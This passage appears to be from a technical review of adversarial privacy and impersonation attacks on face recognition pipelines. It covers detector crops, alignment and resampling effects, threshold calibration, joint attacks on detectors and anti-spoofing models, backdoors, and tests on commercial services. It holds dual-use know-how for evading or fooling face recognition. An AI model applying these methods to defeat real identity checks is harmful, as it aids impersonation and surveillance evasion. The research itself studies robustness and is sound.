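Croft and colleagues isolated the detector's effect by keeping the embedding model fixed. They used 3,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, ten each of 300 people, to attack a single ArcFace model with LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM. They rewrote MI-FGSM and TIP-IM to compute their changes through a crop, as LowKey does. Each attack used crops from one of seven detectors, and they then tested the altered pictures with crops from all seven. The attacker knew the embedding model's weights, so any loss of effectiveness came from the crop.

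The table shows LowKey's results when the attacker used MTCNN's crops. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between an altered photograph and its original. The last two columns show the results of a modified attack that varies the crops.

| Detector in the tested system | Similarity | Success (%) | Similarity, varied crops | Success, varied crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100 | −0.17 | 100 |
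| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99 | −0.07 | 100 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.04 | 98 | −0.06 | 100 |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66 | 0.16 | 90 |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96 | 0.27 | 100 |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95 | 0.29 | 100 |

Replacing MTCNN with Dlib raised the average similarity from −0.58 to 0.56, yet the attack still succeeded in 96% of attempts. With OpenCV, the success rate was only 66%, even though the similarity was lower than with Dlib, which should favour dodging. The explanation is that Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at a false accept rate of 5%. An embedding model may give different people higher similarities on one detector's crops than on another's, which requires a higher threshold. The paper doesn't report the thresholds, but Dlib's must have been well above OpenCV's.

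The paper also doesn't report how many genuine pairs each system rejected without an attack. If ArcFace worked poorly on Dlib's crops, some of the 96% would be ordinary errors.

LowKey pictures made with MediaPipe or CenterFace crops always succeeded against a system with the same detector, but only 22% of the time against a system with OpenCV's detector. This was the largest drop, and every success rate below 47% came from a system with OpenCV's detector. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace crop faces in much the same way, and all three attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time when the researchers swapped one of these detectors for another. An operator who replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace would therefore gain almost no protection against these attacks.

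The choice of resizing method mattered little. Croft's group compared four ways of calculating the smaller picture's pixels, and attacks that worked with one generally worked with the others.

In these tests, the researchers kept the box the detector had drawn on the original photograph, but a real system has to find the face in the altered one. When they ran MTCNN again on pictures made with MTCNN's crops, the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.93 or 0.94 with the old ones, which is equivalent to shifting a square box sideways by 3% to 4% of its width. This small change raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and MI-FGSM's from −0.16 to 0, even though the attacker knew both the detector and the embedding model. The similarity for TIP-IM barely changed, perhaps because it randomly rotates and shifts the picture during the calculation. The paper gives no success rates for this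 test, and a similarity of −0.30 would still be far below any likely threshold.

To make the attacks less dependent on one crop, the researchers averaged the loss over nine versions of the picture at every step. Five used crops from randomly chosen detectors, and four used random scaling and resizing methods. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90% and MI-FGSM's from 69% to 89%. However, the random detectors came from the same software library as the seven in the test, and the researchers don't mention leaving out the target's detector, so the results don't show how well varied crops work against a detector the attacker has never used.

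Croft and colleagues used photographs in which the faces were already aligned, and left the alignment step out of their study.

### From the whole photograph to an aligned face

Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in their 2026 preprint. They first examined how 13 privacy methods published from 2021 to 2026 prepare pictures for the embedding model, reading the released code where there was any. Only TIP-IM detected and aligned the faces in its evaluation. Seven methods shrank the whole photograph to the model's input size, although one of them, Adv-Makeup, started from photographs that someone had aligned beforehand. Four cut out a detector's box without aligning it, and one paper didn't document its procedure. (LowKey is not among the 13, because its developers have not released the source code.)

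A whole photograph that has been shrunk contains hair, shoulders and background as well as the face, and the researchers know of no working system that gives its embedding model such an image. To find out how much this matters, they scored the same altered files twice, first as whole photographs and then after detection, alignment and cropping.

The researchers used four embedding models: IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Each attack used three of them as surrogates and the fourth as the target, and the researchers averaged the results over the four targets. They set every threshold at a false accept rate of 1%, separately for whole and aligned pictures.

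On 1,000 photographs from the FFHQ collection, MI-FGSM dodged recognition in 54.8% of attempts with whole photographs but only 24.4% with aligned faces, a relative drop of 56%. The researchers' own earlier method, which this section calls the allocation attack, uses a network to decide how much each pixel may change and concentrates the changes on the face. Its success rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

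The allocation attack could change some pixels by up to 26 levels, while MI-FGSM could change any pixel by at most 16, so the allocation attack's higher success is not due only to better placement. MI-FGSM's loss is also uncertain, because one of its surrogates, FaceNet, received input with the wrong colour scaling. When the researchers corrected the scaling and recomputed the attack on 300 photographs, the relative loss was 36%.

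### Cropping or resampling

The researchers then added the steps one at a time on a sample of 300 photographs. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed at each step. The uniform version of the allocation attack gives every pixel the same limit.

| Attack | Cropping | Resampling | Rotation | Shifted landmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | −0.4 | −9.5 | −0.4 | +3.8 | −6.6 |
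| Allocation, uniform | −3.6 | −17.8 | −0.3 | +4.4 | −17.3 |
| MI-FGSM | −4.7 | −26.6 | −1.5 | +1.8 | −30.9 |

Cropping removed 39% of the photograph's area but little of the attack's effect. Resampling caused most of the loss. Shrinking the whole photograph from 256 to 112 pixels wide makes each new pixel as wide as about 2.3 old ones. With alignment, each new pixel is only about 1.8 old pixels wide, so the face comes out 1.28 times as wide and the embedding model receives a differently sampled version of the attacker's pattern.

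These numbers depend on the order of the steps, and the researchers recalibrated the threshold after each one. The table is therefore better evidence of which step matters most than of the exact size of each effect.

### Patterns that depend on the sampling grid

When software shrinks a picture, it reads the original at a regular grid of positions. Suppose an attacker makes the pixels in a row alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker, and the software keeps every second pixel. The row in the smaller picture becomes 8 levels lighter if the software starts on a lightened pixel, and 8 levels darker if it starts one pixel later. Real software usually blends neighbouring pixels, but a fine pattern can still change greatly when the grid moves.

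Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs by moving the grid by half a pixel of the small picture, or about 1.1 pixels of the original, without changing the scale or crop. With IR152 as the target, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The allocation attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any target, but it was sensitive to scale. When the researchers enlarged the face in the crop and kept the grid fixed, the attack's success rate on IR152 fell steadily from 95.3% at the original scale to 52.3% at 1.47 times that scale.

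The difference comes largely from how fine the patterns are. By the researchers' measure, fine detail made up 72% of the energy (the sum of the squared changes) in MI-FGSM's perturbation, while broad changes made up 70% of the energy in the allocation attack's. They then computed MI-FGSM's perturbation on a coarse grid of 64 by 64 points and enlarged it to fit the photograph. With this change, the half-pixel shift caused an average loss of 1.2 points instead of 30.0. But the coarser attack was weaker to begin with, with a success rate on whole photographs of 42.9% rather than 59.3%.

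Concentrating the changes on the face also reduced the loss from alignment, from 21.7 points to 6.9, without making the pattern coarser. The average change per pixel stayed the same, but the limit on changes to the face rose from 16 levels to as much as 32, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Sensitivity to the grid can also make an attack appear to transfer better than it does. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace have the same input size, so they sample a whole photograph at the same positions, while FaceNet's larger input uses a different grid. In the main test, MI-FGSM lost between 26 and 53 points to alignment on the first three models, but less than 3 on FaceNet. In a separate test, the loss due to alignment on FaceNet grew from 9.5 points to 28.5 when FaceNet used the other models' grid. Part of the apparent transfer between embedding models therefore came from the surrogate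 and the target sampling the same pixels.

Many transfer rates for prepared crops, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, may include a similar effect. No published test seems to recalculate these rates with a different grid for the target.

### Why the studies disagree about shifted detections

Croft's group found that an attack became weaker when its own perturbation moved the detector's box. In tests by Parlayıcı's group, shifted landmarks raised the success rate by 1.8 to 4.4 points. Both results can be right, because the attackers computed their perturbations for different inputs.

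The perturbations in Croft and colleagues' study were fitted to one particular crop, so the pattern was out of place when the detector moved the crop. The attacks in the study by Parlayıcı and colleagues worked on the whole photograph, so they didn't depend on a particular crop. They moved the detected landmarks by an average of 2.56 pixels, which made the system align the face slightly wrongly. Even without an attack, a badly aligned face is less similar to other pictures of the same person, so misalignment helps anyone who wants to avoid being recognised.

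This explanation, from Parlayıcı and colleagues, is plausible, but neither group ran both kinds of attack through the same pipeline, one that reran the detector on the altered pictures.

### Thresholds copied from earlier papers

Ten of the 13 privacy methods used the same four match thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021 and found the same values, to six decimal places, in the code of seven later methods. None of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated. The table shows how many pairs of different people wrongly match at these thresholds, when the intended rate is 1%.

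| Model | Copied threshold | Threshold calibrated on whole photographs | False accepts, whole (%) | False accepts, aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.32 | 1.41 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.67 | 1.82 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.38 | 2.04 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.36 | 0.79 |

The copied thresholds suit aligned faces fairly well. Whole photographs of different people need higher thresholds because their similar framing and backgrounds make them resemble each other more than aligned faces do. FFHQ does not label who is in each picture, but the researchers found the same pattern in CelebA-HQ, which does.

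Faces that are cropped to the detector's box without being aligned also need their own threshold. With thresholds calibrated for aligned faces, three newer models wrongly accepted 2.6% to 8.9% of pairs when the faces were only cropped. This supports the explanation for the odd results with Dlib and OpenCV.

When the threshold is too low, dodging looks harder than it is and impersonation looks easier. With the copied thresholds, MI-FGSM appeared to lose 19.3 points from alignment instead of 30.5. Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published impersonation methods that add makeup to a photograph. On whole photographs, calibrating the thresholds reduced the measured success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

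At calibrated thresholds, alignment did not clearly weaken impersonation. AMT-GAN lost 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and DiffAM gained 8.1, nearly all of it on MobileFace. But both methods apply makeup, a broad change that a half-pixel shift barely affects, so the result may be due more to the makeup than to the impersonation goal. The researchers did not test a fine-grained attack such as MI-FGSM for impersonation.

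Their DiffAM results also need caution. DiffAM's developers reported an average success rate of 75.8%, but Parlayıcı's group reached only 31.6% with the released code and the same copied thresholds. Using all five of the developers' reference makeups closed about 15% of the gap, and the group could not explain the rest.

### A measure that needs no threshold

The difference between two success rates may not show how much the scores changed. If an attack almost never works, its success rate can barely fall, and a very strong attack may still pass the threshold after losing much of its effect. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compared the cosine similarities directly.

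For a threshold $\tau$, they define the margin of a dodging attack as $\tau-\cos$, where $\cos$ is the similarity between the altered photograph and the original. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. Moving from whole photographs to aligned faces changes the margin by

$$\Delta m=(\tau_{\text{aligned}}-\tau_{\text{whole}})-(\cos_{\text{aligned}}-\cos_{\text{whole}})$$

For an unaltered photograph, both similarities equal 1, and only the difference between the thresholds remains. That difference has nothing to do with the attack, so the researchers subtract it and obtain

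$$\Delta\cos=\cos_{\text{whole}}-\cos_{\text{aligned}}$$

In an invented example, an altered face has a similarity to its owner of 0.20 in the whole photograph, where the threshold is 0.30. After alignment, the similarity is 0.31 and the threshold is 0.27. The margin (threshold minus similarity) falls from 0.10 to −0.04, a change of −0.14. The lower threshold accounts for −0.03 of that change, and the higher similarity accounts for the other −0.11 (0.20 minus 0.31). When the similarity part is negative, the altered face looks more like its owner after alignment.

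The cosine shift was much steadier than the success rate. When MI-FGSM could change each colour value by 8 levels, alignment lowered its success rate by 2.7 points. The drop was 22.2 points at 16 levels and 5.2 at 32. The cosine shift stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 over the whole range. But an operator can't use it to work out how many faces would escape recognition, because that still depends on the threshold.

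### Larger losses on newer models

The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019. Parlayıcı and colleagues also scored the altered FFHQ photographs on three newer models from the InsightFace library, none of which the attacker had used as a surrogate. On average, alignment reduced MI-FGSM's success from 40.9% to 1.9% and the allocation attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%. In a smaller test, they replaced their own code with InsightFace's detector, alignment and embedding software. An attack computed on whole photographs still lost 38 to 55 points, so the losses don't depend on how they programmed the alignment.

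The cosine shift was also larger on the newer models. For MI-FGSM, it averaged −0.239, compared with −0.109 on the older four. For the allocation attack, it averaged −0.142, compared with −0.013. The paper describes the allocation attack's shift as 10.7 times as large, but this overstates the difference. The older average is close to zero partly because MobileFace's shift had the opposite sign and offset much of the others'. Without MobileFace, the older average is −0.063, and the newer shift is a little over twice as large. The researchers could explain only part of MobileFace's behaviour.

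### Attacks computed for the aligned face

Before running the test, Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted that if a perturbation works best on the grid for which the attacker computed it, TIP-IM would do better on aligned faces than on whole photographs. As predicted, TIP-IM's dodging success was higher on aligned faces (42.9%) than on whole photographs (17.8%), a gain of 25.2 points before rounding, and it improved on all four models.

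Testing on whole photographs can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. In a comparison of four attacks, TIP-IM came last by 42 points on whole photographs but was within the range of the other three on aligned faces. The researchers' version of TIP-IM used different target faces and surrogates from the original, so its success rates can't be compared with the published ones.

They also took TIP-IM's landmarks from the unaltered photographs, which leaves out any shift the attack causes in the detector's output. The omission probably matters little here, because Croft and colleagues found that rerunning MTCNN hardly changed TIP-IM's average similarity.

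Other attacks can gain the same advantage if the attacker includes alignment in the calculation, as LowKey did. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\cos\big(f(A_{\ell'}(x+\delta)),\,f(A_{\ell}(x))\big)\Big],\qquad \ell'=\ell+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\ell$ holds the five detected landmarks and $A_\ell$ aligns and crops the face accordingly. The gradient passes through the alignment but not through the detector. To allow for a detector that places the landmarks differently, Parlayıcı's group moved them randomly at each step, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 pixels. About half of the steps used the whole photograph instead, in case a system skips alignment.

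With this change, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6% against the four older models, and the allocation attack's rose from 86.0% to 98.2%. Both attacks did nearly as well when the system used RetinaFace, although the attacker had used only MTCNN's landmarks. Against the newer models, MI-FGSM's average success rate rose from 1.9% to 47.3%, and the allocation attack's rose from 35.1% to 83.9%. Alignment is therefore weak protection against an attacker who expects it.

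About half of the allocation attack's improvement came from randomly rescaling the picture, which requires no knowledge of the landmarks. This fits the results for input diversity, a similar method. Alignment weakened input diversity by only 10.8 points, compared with 21.8 for plain MI-FGSM in the same test.

An attacker who is certain that the system aligns faces could leave the whole photograph out. On two newer models, this raised MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces from 77.3% to 89.7% and from 60.3% to 75.3%, but lowered its success on whole photographs by 35 and 19 percentage points.

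### Tests on commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted about 100 of their altered photographs to two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, which prepare the faces with their own software. The table compares the dodging rates, in per cent, with those from laboratory tests on IR152. The Rekognition rates use the match threshold that Amazon documents.

| Attack | IR152, whole photograph | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
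|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| MI-FGSM, computed through alignment | 76 | 65 | 57 | 54 |
| Allocation | 100 | 72 | 62 | 18 |
| Allocation, computed through alignment | 99 | 99 | 89 | 74 |

The tests with aligned faces predicted the results on Face++ with an average error of 7 points, compared with 32 for the tests with whole photographs. The aligned-face tests were less accurate for Rekognition, where the allocation attack succeeded far less often than in the laboratory.

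The services also use unknown embedding models, so MI-FGSM's fall from 72% in the laboratory to 13% on Face++ could come from the alignment, from poor transfer to another model, or from both. The improvement from computing an attack through alignment is stronger evidence of alignment's effect, because the researchers submitted versions of the same photographs to the same service. On Face++, the improvement was 43 points for MI-FGSM and 27 points for the allocation attack.

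On Rekognition, the researchers could not set a threshold for a false accept rate of 1%, because none of the 300 pairs of different people scored above 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. At Amazon's documented threshold of 80, the gains were 46 and 56 points. LowKey's much stronger result on Rekognition in 2021 is not directly comparable, because it came from searches of a large gallery and LowKey set no fixed limit on how much a pixel could change.

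## Attacks designed to affect both the detector and the embedding model

An attack that still works after alignment fails as an impersonation if the detector doesn't find the altered face. Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to ensure that it does. A few researchers have computed a single altered picture to affect both the embedding model and a second network, either the detector or an anti-spoofing model, which is meant to reject photographs, masks and screens shown in place of a live face. The benefit to an attacker depends on the goal and on what the system does when it finds no face.

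### How the results for each component combine

Let $D$ mean that the detector finds the altered face, $T$ that the matcher then matches it with the target, and $O$ that the matcher matches it with the attacker's own record. Impersonation needs both detection and a false match:

$$P(\text{impersonation})=P(D)\,P(T\mid D)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Dodging fails only if the detector finds the face and the matcher recognises it. If a missed face has no consequences, then

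$$P(\text{dodging})=1-P(D)\,P(O\mid D)$$

If the system raises an alarm when it finds no face, the attacker needs the detector to find the face and the matcher to reject it:

$$P(\text{dodging with alarm})=P(D)\,\big(1-P(O\mid D)\big)$$

The conditional probabilities cover only the faces that the detector found, in the crops it produced. An experiment on ready-made crops also includes faces that the detector would have missed. Multiplying that experiment's success rate by the detection rate is therefore correct only if the missed faces are no easier or harder to match than the others.

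Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs and the detector finds the face in 70. When the matcher is given ready-made crops of all 100 faces, it makes the error the attacker wants on 60. If the two results were unrelated, 60% of the 70 detected faces, or 42, would fool the matcher. But a stronger pattern may be more likely both to fool the matcher and to hide the face from the detector. If 28 of the 60 errors are on faces the detector missed, only 32 detected faces fool the matcher.

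| Attacker's goal | Successes if unrelated | Successes in the example | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 42 | 32 | 30 to 60 |
| Dodging, with alarm | 42 | 32 | 30 to 60 |
| Dodging, no alarm | 72 | 62 | 60 to 90 |

The detector missed only 30 faces, so at least 30 of the 60 errors must be on faces it found. With a detection rate of 70% and an impersonation rate of 60% on crops, the whole system's impersonation rate could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Even this range assumes that the attack works as well on the detector's own crops as on the ready-made ones, and alignment often weakens the attack.

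### Three attacks on MTCNN and an embedding model

In 2023, Singh and colleagues computed adversarial eyeglass frames to attack the face detector MTCNN and an embedding model together. They knew the weights of both models and added the frames to photographs digitally.

Their detectable impersonation attack makes the face match a target while keeping it detectable by MTCNN. The detectable evasion attack keeps the matcher from recognizing the face but leaves the face detectable, so that it doesn't set off an alarm for missing faces. The undetectable evasion attack is intended for surveillance cameras without such an alarm, and tries to keep MTCNN from detecting the face and the matcher from recognizing it.

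All three attacks minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{det}+\mathcal{L}_{match}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{match}$ uses the usual distance between embedding vectors. For impersonation, it is the distance to the target's embedding, and for evasion, it is the negative of the distance to the embedding of the attacker's registered photograph. The attacker minimizes the total loss with projected gradient descent, so both networks influence every step.

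The detection loss uses only P-Net, the first network in MTCNN's cascade. Let $Y_{kl}$ be the probability P-Net gives for a face in the window at position $(k,l)$. Let $A_{kl}$ be 1 if P-Net detected a face there in the unaltered photograph, and 0 otherwise. The losses for keeping a face visible and for hiding it are

$$\mathcal{L}_{show}=\sum_{k,l}\big(KA_{kl}-A_{kl}Y_{kl}\big)^s,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{hide}=\sum_{k,l}\big(A_{kl}Y_{kl}-KA_{kl}\big)^s$$

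The attacker chooses the margin $K$ and the exponent $s$. The weight $\alpha$ matters because the two parts of the total loss have different scales. If 20 windows lie on the face and each contributes 0.25, the detection loss is 5, while the distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 2. With $\alpha=1$, the attack could easily improve the detection part of the loss while making the matching part worse.

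Attacking P-Net alone can hide a face, as Kaziakhmedov's group found, but it is less reliable for keeping a face visible, because either of the later networks can still reject it. The hiding loss fails to count windows that scored below the threshold in the unaltered photograph, so one of them could rise above the threshold during the attack without adding to the loss.

### When showing and hiding a face use the same loss

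For a window on the face, the two detection losses contribute $(K-Y)^s$ and $(Y-K)^s$, and

$$(Y-K)^s=(-1)^s\,(K-Y)^s$$

For any even exponent $s$, such as 2, $(-1)^s$ equals 1 and the two losses are identical. They are smallest when $Y=K$, so minimizing them moves the face probability towards the margin.

With $K=1$ and $s=2$, a window with a face probability of 0.6 contributes 0.16 to either loss. Lowering the probability to 0.4, as a hiding attack should, raises the contribution to 0.36, so an attacker who minimised this loss would make the face easier to detect. Setting $K=0$ for the hiding attack fixes this, because the contribution then falls from 0.36 to 0.16 as the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

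With an odd exponent, the losses have opposite signs and push the probability in opposite directions even with the same margin. (The paper allows any positive exponent, but one such as 1.5 gives no real number when the value in brackets is negative.)

The paper gives no values for $K$, $s$ or $\alpha$, and it defines the margin the same way for both losses. The probabilities moved in the intended directions in the experiments, so the team presumably used an odd exponent or changed the margin, but anyone reproducing the attack would have to guess which.

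### Results on five people per attack

For each attack, Singh's team took five photographs of each of five people from the VGGFace2 collection and repeated the attack three times. The embedding model, a Squeeze-and-Excitation Inception ResNet, was also trained on VGGFace2 and had a test accuracy of 99.37%. The hiding attack used a thin frame. The attacks that had to keep the face visible used a large one, which covers more of the face and gives the attacker more pixels to change.

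The table gives the range of P-Net's average face probability over the five people. The unoptimised frames contained random noise, so they control for the effect of covering the face.

| Attack | No frame | Unoptimised frame | Optimised frame | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable impersonation | 0.78–0.93 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 | 100% for four people, 67% for one |
| Detectable evasion | 0.71–0.89 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 | 100% for all five |
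| Undetectable evasion | 0.74–0.87 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 | 100% for all five |

The large unoptimised frame lowered P-Net's face probability below the usual threshold of 0.6. After optimisation, the probability was higher than for the bare face in nine of the ten cases with large frames.

The result for the one person with 67% overall success shows why the test has to include the detector. The attack fooled the matcher every time for this person, so an experiment on the embedding model alone would have measured 100% success. In the impersonation rule, $P(T\mid D)$ was 1 and $P(D)$ was evidently about 0.67. But according to the paper's text, MTCNN could detect every picture in this attack, which contradicts the table. The person's average face probability was 0.85, with the widest spread in the study (±0.28), so the high average may include a few low scores.

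Averages are also weak evidence for the hiding attack. If nine windows on a face score 0.4 and one scores 0.8, the average is 0.44, but P-Net still proposes the face. The overall success rate is better evidence, although the paper reports it inconsistently too, as 100% for all five people in the table but as success for "almost all identities" in the text.

Five people are too few to establish how often the attacks work. An attack that worked on only 55% of people would work on all five people in a random sample about one time in 20. Repeating the attack on the same people shows that it doesn't depend much on the random starting pattern, but gives little evidence about whether it would work on other people.

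The published algorithm also passes the same image to the detector and the embedding model, with no alignment step between them. If the attacker fitted the pattern to one crop and MTCNN then produced a different one, the attack might have less effect on matching. The team did not print the glasses frames, and earlier tests of worn glasses had found that attacks worked considerably less well on new photographs than on the attacker's training photographs.

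### Comparing joint attacks with attacks on one component

Singh's team also attacked the detector and the matcher separately, using both frame sizes. These attacks always succeeded against the component they targeted but succeeded less than half the time against the other, and their reported overall success rate was below 50%. The joint attacks therefore appear to be at least twice as successful. But these baseline figures come from one short paragraph without a results table, and the paragraph combines goals that need different rules.

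For dodging without an alarm, the rules contradict the reported advantage. If an attack on the matcher always works, $P(O\mid D)$ is 0, and the success rate is

$$1-P(D)\times 0=1$$

whether or not the detector finds the face. If an attack on the detector always works, $P(D)$ is 0 and the result is again 1. Either single-component attack already succeeds every time, so the joint attack cannot do better. An overall rate below 50% makes sense here only if the researchers required both components to fail. Their own description of surveillance systems states that one failure is enough.

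The results for the large unoptimised frame also suggest that large enough glasses might let someone avoid a camera without an alarm, with no calculation needed.

Singh and colleagues argue, plausibly, that hiding from both networks gives the attacker a second chance if one part of the attack fails. Suppose that on an unfamiliar system the detector misses 50% of the altered faces and the matcher fails to recognise 60% of the rest. Dodging then succeeds in 80% of attempts, more than either part would achieve alone. But in the published test each part worked every time, so the test could not show whether one part makes up for the other's failures. A test on an unknown detector or with printed frames could have shown this.

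The case for a joint attack is much stronger for impersonation, and for dodging when an undetected face raises an alarm. In both cases the detector must find the face, so an attack that always fools the matcher succeeds only as often as the face is detected. If the baseline used the large frame, a success rate below 50% is consistent with the low face probabilities that the unoptimised frame produced. Adding the detector to the loss lets the attacker use a large pattern and still have the face detected.

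An attacker might also avoid the problem by using a smaller frame. The thin unoptimised frame left P-Net's average between 0.66 and 0.82, above the usual threshold. The paper doesn't separately report how often a thin frame optimised only against the matcher achieved impersonation. That would be the most informative baseline, because it would show whether the attacker needs the large frame.

### Anti-spoofing as a filter

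Many systems run an anti-spoofing model before the embedding model. It gives each face a score for how likely it is to be live, and the system rejects faces below a threshold. If $L$ means that the face passes this check, the rule for impersonation becomes

$$P(\text{impersonation})=P(D)\,P(L\mid D)\,P(T\mid D,L)$$

In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the last two factors. They took 1,000 pairs of different people from OULU-NPU, a collection of live faces and spoof pictures, which are photographs of printed faces or faces on a screen. Each attack altered a spoof picture so that it would match another person's live photograph and also pass as live.

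The attacker had the weights of two surrogate models, MobileFace for embedding and IADG for anti-spoofing. The attack targeted three other embedding models and a second anti-spoofing model, AMEL.

Reference-free multi-level alignment (RMA) is a three-part attack method. To fool the embedding model, it makes the altered face resemble the target in several of the network's intermediate layers as well as in the final vector. This is meant to make the attack depend less on how the particular surrogate model produces that vector.

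To fool the anti-spoofing model, RMA also works on intermediate layers. It treats the rest of the network as roughly linear, so that the live score is

$$G(x)\approx w\cdot h(x)+b$$

where $h(x)$ holds the outputs of one layer. The software doesn't work out the weights $w$. It spends a few trial steps raising all the outputs and a few lowering them, and keeps the direction that gives the higher live score. An obvious alternative would be to copy the intermediate features of a particular live photograph, but the researchers found that this transferred less well to AMEL.

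The last part adjusts the weights of the two losses at every step according to how much each has already fallen. This addresses a difficulty in Singh's method, where one fixed weight, $\alpha$, has to suit the whole calculation.

The table compares RMA with older attacks that target only the embedding model. It gives the percentages of pictures that fooled IR152, AMEL, and both. The fourth column is the product of the two separate rates, which is the percentage expected to fool both if fooling one were unrelated to fooling the other.

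| Attack | Fooled IR152 | Fooled AMEL | Product | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic vector attack | 23.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Input diversity | 34.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| DFANet | 30.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| BPFA | 34.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| RMA | 61.3 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

For RMA, the product is about four percentage points too low, and it is also too low for the other two embedding models. Of the pictures that passed AMEL, 71% also fooled IR152, compared with 61.3% of all the pictures. With 1,000 pairs, that difference is too large to be due to chance. Pictures that fooled one model were more likely to fool the other, whereas in the invented example above they were less likely to. Multiplying separate rates can therefore give a result that is too high or too low.

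RMA passed the anti-spoofing check in 94.4% of attempts against IADG, a model whose weights the attacker had, and fooled both IADG and the embedding model, IR152, in 58.7%. The combined rate was half as high against the unseen anti-spoofing model. IR152 was unseen in both cases.

Results for the separate parts of the method show that improving an attack against one component may barely help against the whole system. Matching the target in several layers raised success against IR152 from 23.5% to 62.3%. But the share of pictures that fooled both IR152 and AMEL rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%, because AMEL still rejected nearly all of them. Adding the anti-spoofing loss raised the combined rate to 14.7%, and balancing the two losses raised it to 29.1%. The complete method still fooled IR152 in 61.3% of attempts, so targeting AMEL as well barely reduced success against IR152.

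Adversarial training of the embedding model did not make RMA less effective. RMA fooled adversarially trained versions of the three target models in 63% to 74% of attempts, compared with 56% to 61% for the ordinary versions. The paper doesn't explain the higher rates, which could be partly due to different thresholds.

### What the filter was rejecting

AMEL rejected about 97% of the older attacks, but their adversarial changes may not be the main reason. Every picture started as a photograph of a print or a screen, which an anti-spoofing model is trained to reject. The older attacks weren't designed to make a spoof pass as a live face, so the rejections may only show that they didn't do this. The paper doesn't report how many of the unaltered spoof pictures passed the check, so we can't tell how much the adversarial changes affected the result.

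The attack changes pixel values after the camera has taken the picture, so the attacker must be able to alter the file. Someone with that access could start from an ordinary photograph of their own live face, which would probably pass the check more easily than the experiment's starting image. A person wearing adversarial glasses would also present a live face, with real skin and depth. The experiment doesn't show how often an anti-spoofing model would reject either kind of attack.

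An earlier preprint with the same title, by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), used a different method and reports higher combined success rates, but these should be treated with caution. It defines combined success as the share of attempts that fool both models, which cannot exceed the share that fool either one. Yet with MobileFace as the surrogate, it reports 56.2% combined success with IADG and only 41% to 45% success on the three unseen embedding models.

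The figures fit if the researchers included the surrogate, MobileFace, in the average. If the attack always fools MobileFace, the average over the four embedding models is about 58%, and multiplying this by the 97% success rate against IADG gives about 56%. The preprint's combined rate of 37.2% against AMEL probably includes MobileFace too, so it does not show that the older method was better than RMA, which the 2025 paper tests separately on each unseen embedding model.

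Both versions claim to be the first to attack the two kinds of model using the gradients of both, but the idea of attacking them together is older. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) already cites a paper on adversarial examples against face recognition with anti-spoofing, for use in replay attacks, where someone shows a recording to the camera.

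### Backdoors in one component

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined whether a backdoor planted in one network survives the other steps. A backdoor is a hidden response, learned from manipulated training data, that a particular pattern (the trigger) sets off. The researchers combined two detectors, two anti-spoofing models and five embedding models into 20 pipelines and tested 15 attack scenarios, all for impersonation. In most of them, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone wearing the same trigger can then match the insider. In one pipeline, a backdoored embedding model wrongly matched up to 97.8% of the pairs that reached it, but the best success rate for the whole pipeline was 71.3%. The anti-spoofing model stopped about a fifth of the faces with a trigger spread over the whole face and about four-fifths of those with a small patch. A backdoor that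 made the detector rotate the landmarks had an overall success rate of up to 93.4%, because the badly aligned faces of different people matched each other. An optimised mask pattern that needed no backdoor did about as well as the small patches, which suggests that ordinary adversarial examples can also survive several steps. Le Roux's group multiplied conditional rates, as the rules above require, but used average precision for the detector. That measure also depends on false boxes and the ranking of scores, so the product is only an approximate success rate. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, reached 100% success in some tests of backdoors in anti-spoofing models, but they tested those models without a detector or embedding model.

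### Defending the whole sequence

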